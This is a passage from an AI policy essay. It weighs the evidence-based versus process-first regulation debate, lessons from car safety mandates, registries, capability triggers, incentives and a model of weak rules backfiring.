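Casper and colleagues aim much of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. It argued that policies that commit a government heavily should require a high standard of evidence about the risk. It asked for classifications of the risks and of possible policies, research on how much AI adds to each risk, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues find these goals too vague, since existing reports arguably meet some of them already. They also complain that the article did not disclose the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to companies. It should have disclosed them, but the omission does not show that its argument is wrong.

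The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because both want policy to produce evidence as well as follow it. Casper and colleagues divide regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules would produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring.

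The main difference is that Casper and colleagues would require developers to supply this information, whereas the 2024 article did not give regulators a particular role in collecting it. Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because a company that voluntarily publishes its failures looks worse than a rival that stays silent, and a legal duty on both removes that disadvantage.

Their list of 15 measures includes registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI. California and New York have since passed laws requiring published safety plans and incident reports.

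Some safeguards are hard to place in either category. Their list includes labels on AI-generated content, although requiring a watermark means requiring a specific safeguard in the product. A requirement to run a classifier seems substantive, since a developer could not release the model without one. If so, the best-known reply to evidence-based policy supports collecting evidence on classifiers now but does not, by itself, justify requiring them.

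Casper and colleagues also treat the burden of process rules as very light, which is fair for registration but less so for repeated outside assessments. The greater danger is that a legislature passes process rules and then goes no further. Casper and colleagues expect companies to behave better once courts and the public can examine their documents, but the study of court cases suggests that outsiders often cannot get those documents.

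### How far the differences from cars matter

Car thieves try to defeat car security, so rules requiring it help address a common objection to comparing AI with cars, which is that AI safeguards face attackers while nobody tries to make ESC fail. The European Union required every new car to have an engine immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right electronic key. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that the device cut car theft by 40 percent, after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros.

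In the United States, legislation gave carmakers incentives to improve security on the models that thieves favoured. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, finds that theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80 percent compared with a matched group. Some of that gap could be due to thieves switching to the other vehicles. Even so, the two studies show that a safeguard does not have to be unbeatable to reduce deliberate harm. In the European study, the mandate came before the evidence, the reverse of the usual order. It put immobilisers in all new cars, whatever their owners wanted, which let the researchers measure the effect.

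AI is still the harder case. A thief has to defeat each car separately, whereas one person can publish a jailbreak for everyone to use. Thieves who gave up on protected cars had to find older ones, and there were fewer of those every year. Someone refused by one AI model can turn to open-weight models, which are improving.

Rapid change may make a rule obsolete before it takes effect, which is usually an argument for waiting, but it also weakens the evidence that people are waiting for. Kahane published his large study of ESC in 2014, seven years after the rule, and the device was still much the same. A seven-year study of an AI safeguard would describe a product that no longer existed. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for evidence about new risks, which emerges slowly, leaves people exposed.

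A third difference, harm to outsiders, favours acting sooner. ESC mostly protects the people in the car, so buyers had a reason to want it. A classifier against weapons protects strangers, while the customer puts up with false refusals and gets almost none of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues observe that many AI harms fall on people outside the transaction and that legal liability for them remains unclear. Voluntary adoption was therefore a better reason to delay a rule for ESC than it is for classifiers. People who want to wait can answer that an attack would do enormous damage to a developer's reputation. That risk should motivate a large company with a valuable name, but it does little to restrain a small company or an anonymous developer.

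The remaining objection is global competition. The R Street Institute article warns that conflicting state laws could let China take the lead in AI, as it says China has already caught up in electric and driverless cars. It attributes that progress to consistent national policy that leaves room for local experiments. This supports replacing fifty state rules with one federal rule, but it doesn't support having no rule at all. China itself requires labels on AI-generated content.

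A car safety standard applies to every car sold in the country, including imports, so it gives foreign makers no advantage there. An AI rule could work the same way for services sold to American customers. It would not cover a model that a user downloads from abroad, and it could put American companies at a disadvantage in countries without the rule. How much this matters depends on the safeguard. An extra 1 percent in computing costs is unlikely to decide which country leads, but weeks of delay or heavy blocking of scientific questions could drive away customers.

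### Courses between a mandate and waiting

A government could require evidence first and safeguards later. Hadfield proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data it was trained on, which tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to pass any test. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model is registered, so the government could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration. The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous AI is.

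Registration can also become a permanent substitute for safeguards. A legislature could reduce that risk by setting a date by which the regulator must either require a safeguard or explain publicly why the evidence is insufficient. Congress set a similar deadline for technology to prevent drunk driving, and NHTSA missed it, so a deadline helps only if someone can enforce it.

Governments could also set the required result and revise it on a schedule. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments define acceptable outcomes and license private companies to enforce them. A government might decide, for example, that an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Licensed regulators would work out the tests, and each developer would choose one of these firms and meet its requirements.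 Competition among the firms could produce better tests faster than a government agency would, but it could also reward lenient firms, because developers are the customers. Hadfield answers that the government would keep checking whether each regulator achieved the outcome. That works well only for outcomes that someone can measure, such as the accident rates of driverless cars, and no one can measure the risk of a biological attack.

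Some proposals compensate for the regulator's ignorance by making developers prove that they comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the usual reason, that developers know more about their models and should therefore bear the risk of failing to show that they meet the standard. The paper proves that such a scheme can work for some rules but is impossible for others, so shifting the burden of proof is not a general solution when nobody knows how to test whether a standard is met.

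Lawmakers can also write a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on what should follow. One of Governor Newsom's complaints about California's SB 1047 was that it would burden models that pose little danger, and this kind of rule avoids that. But it depends on testing for the dangerous ability. Developers who run the test themselves have a reason not to find that ability, and even a test run honestly can miss something that a user later discovers.

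Three bills in Congress come close to this approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would oversee tests of advanced models and have the power to block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government testers inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.
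- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the House draft from June, also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal standards.

Under the SAFE draft, emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. Starting with emergency powers is still sensible, because they don't need a finished standard, and the regulator would have 18 months to write one. That time would be wasted if nobody used it to collect evidence. The White House is moving faster on safety audits, and has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside auditors by December 31.

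Developers will try to influence where any trigger is set. Safety advocates complained in October that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Paying for safety instead of requiring it

Governments can use incentives instead of a mandate. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) begins with the example of Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. He proposes tax credits for safety research, a credit for customers who buy AI services certified as safe, preference in government purchasing, patents that inventors must license on fair terms, and public awards. The customer credit would also give foreign developers a reason to make their products qualify.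 Arbel concedes that there is no "three-point seat belt for AI" yet, but hopes that incentives would help someone invent it.

The research credit is the most convincing part. It copies a 1983 law that led drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. Those companies had plenty of money, and that law's credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of its computing power and, by his account, gave it 1 or 2 percent. The research credit does not require anyone to know which safeguard works best.

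The customer credit is harder to defend, because someone must first decide which services are safe, and that requires the same test that a mandate lacks. The credit could also be expensive. Arbel mentions a credit of perhaps 10 percent. On hypothetical annual sales of $30 billion, that would cost taxpayers $3 billion a year, six times the cost of the narrow classifier in the break-even example.

Arbel's evidence that recognition works also suffers from selection bias. He reports that workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about half the average for their industries. But safe workplaces are more likely to join, so the gap may be weak evidence of the programme's effect. Analysts of ESC faced the same problem and had to exclude buyers who had chosen the device.

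Arbel wrote in April that there was little support in Washington for mandates, but the three bills show more support now. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a president who prefers light regulation could still veto any bill, so incentives may remain the easiest measure to pass.

| Course | What it depends on | Main weakness |
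|---|---|---|
| Evidence first, safeguards later | Power to demand records | The second step may never come |
| Outcome levels, revised on a schedule | A measurable outcome | Developers may pick a lenient private regulator |
| Triggers tied to ability | A reliable test of ability | Harm may come before the test detects the danger |
| Incentives | For customer credits, a definition of "safe" | Careless companies can ignore them |

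### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model to show how a mild rule could reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt AI models for particular uses, and not to the models' developers. Legislators short of evidence may be tempted to start with such a rule.

In the simplest version, a developer first raises a product's safety from zero to *b*₀. An adapter then raises it to *b*₁, and the two share revenue equal to *b*₁. Each pays the square of its own contribution, so small improvements are cheap and large ones expensive. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

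developer: ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

adapter: ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

Without a rule, the developer and the adapter each contribute 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter to reach 0.38. The developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the adapter must supply all of the required safety to stay in business. The adapter does just enough to comply, and safety falls to 0.38.

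| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last row shows the other main result, that suitable rules on both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits. Each company would gain if the other did more on safety, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise binding.

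The harmful effect occurs only when the required level is below what the companies would have reached anyway. A rule that requires what companies already do, as the ESC standard did, therefore avoids this effect if the regulator knows what they already do. This is harder to know when there are many kinds of adapter. In one example with three kinds, a single minimum level reduced safety for two of them and lowered total safety.

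The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, that everyone obeys the rule and that a regulator can measure safety exactly. The first assumption matters most. If customers paid nothing for protection against weapons, the developer would provide none without a rule, so a weak rule could not displace any voluntary protection. Such displacement is more plausible for protections that customers value, such as those for children and people in crisis.

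California's companion chatbot law places its duties on the operator, which may use another company's model. Nobody has shown that this has led any developer to do less about safety, but a legislature could guard against that possibility by also placing a duty on the company that supplies the model.
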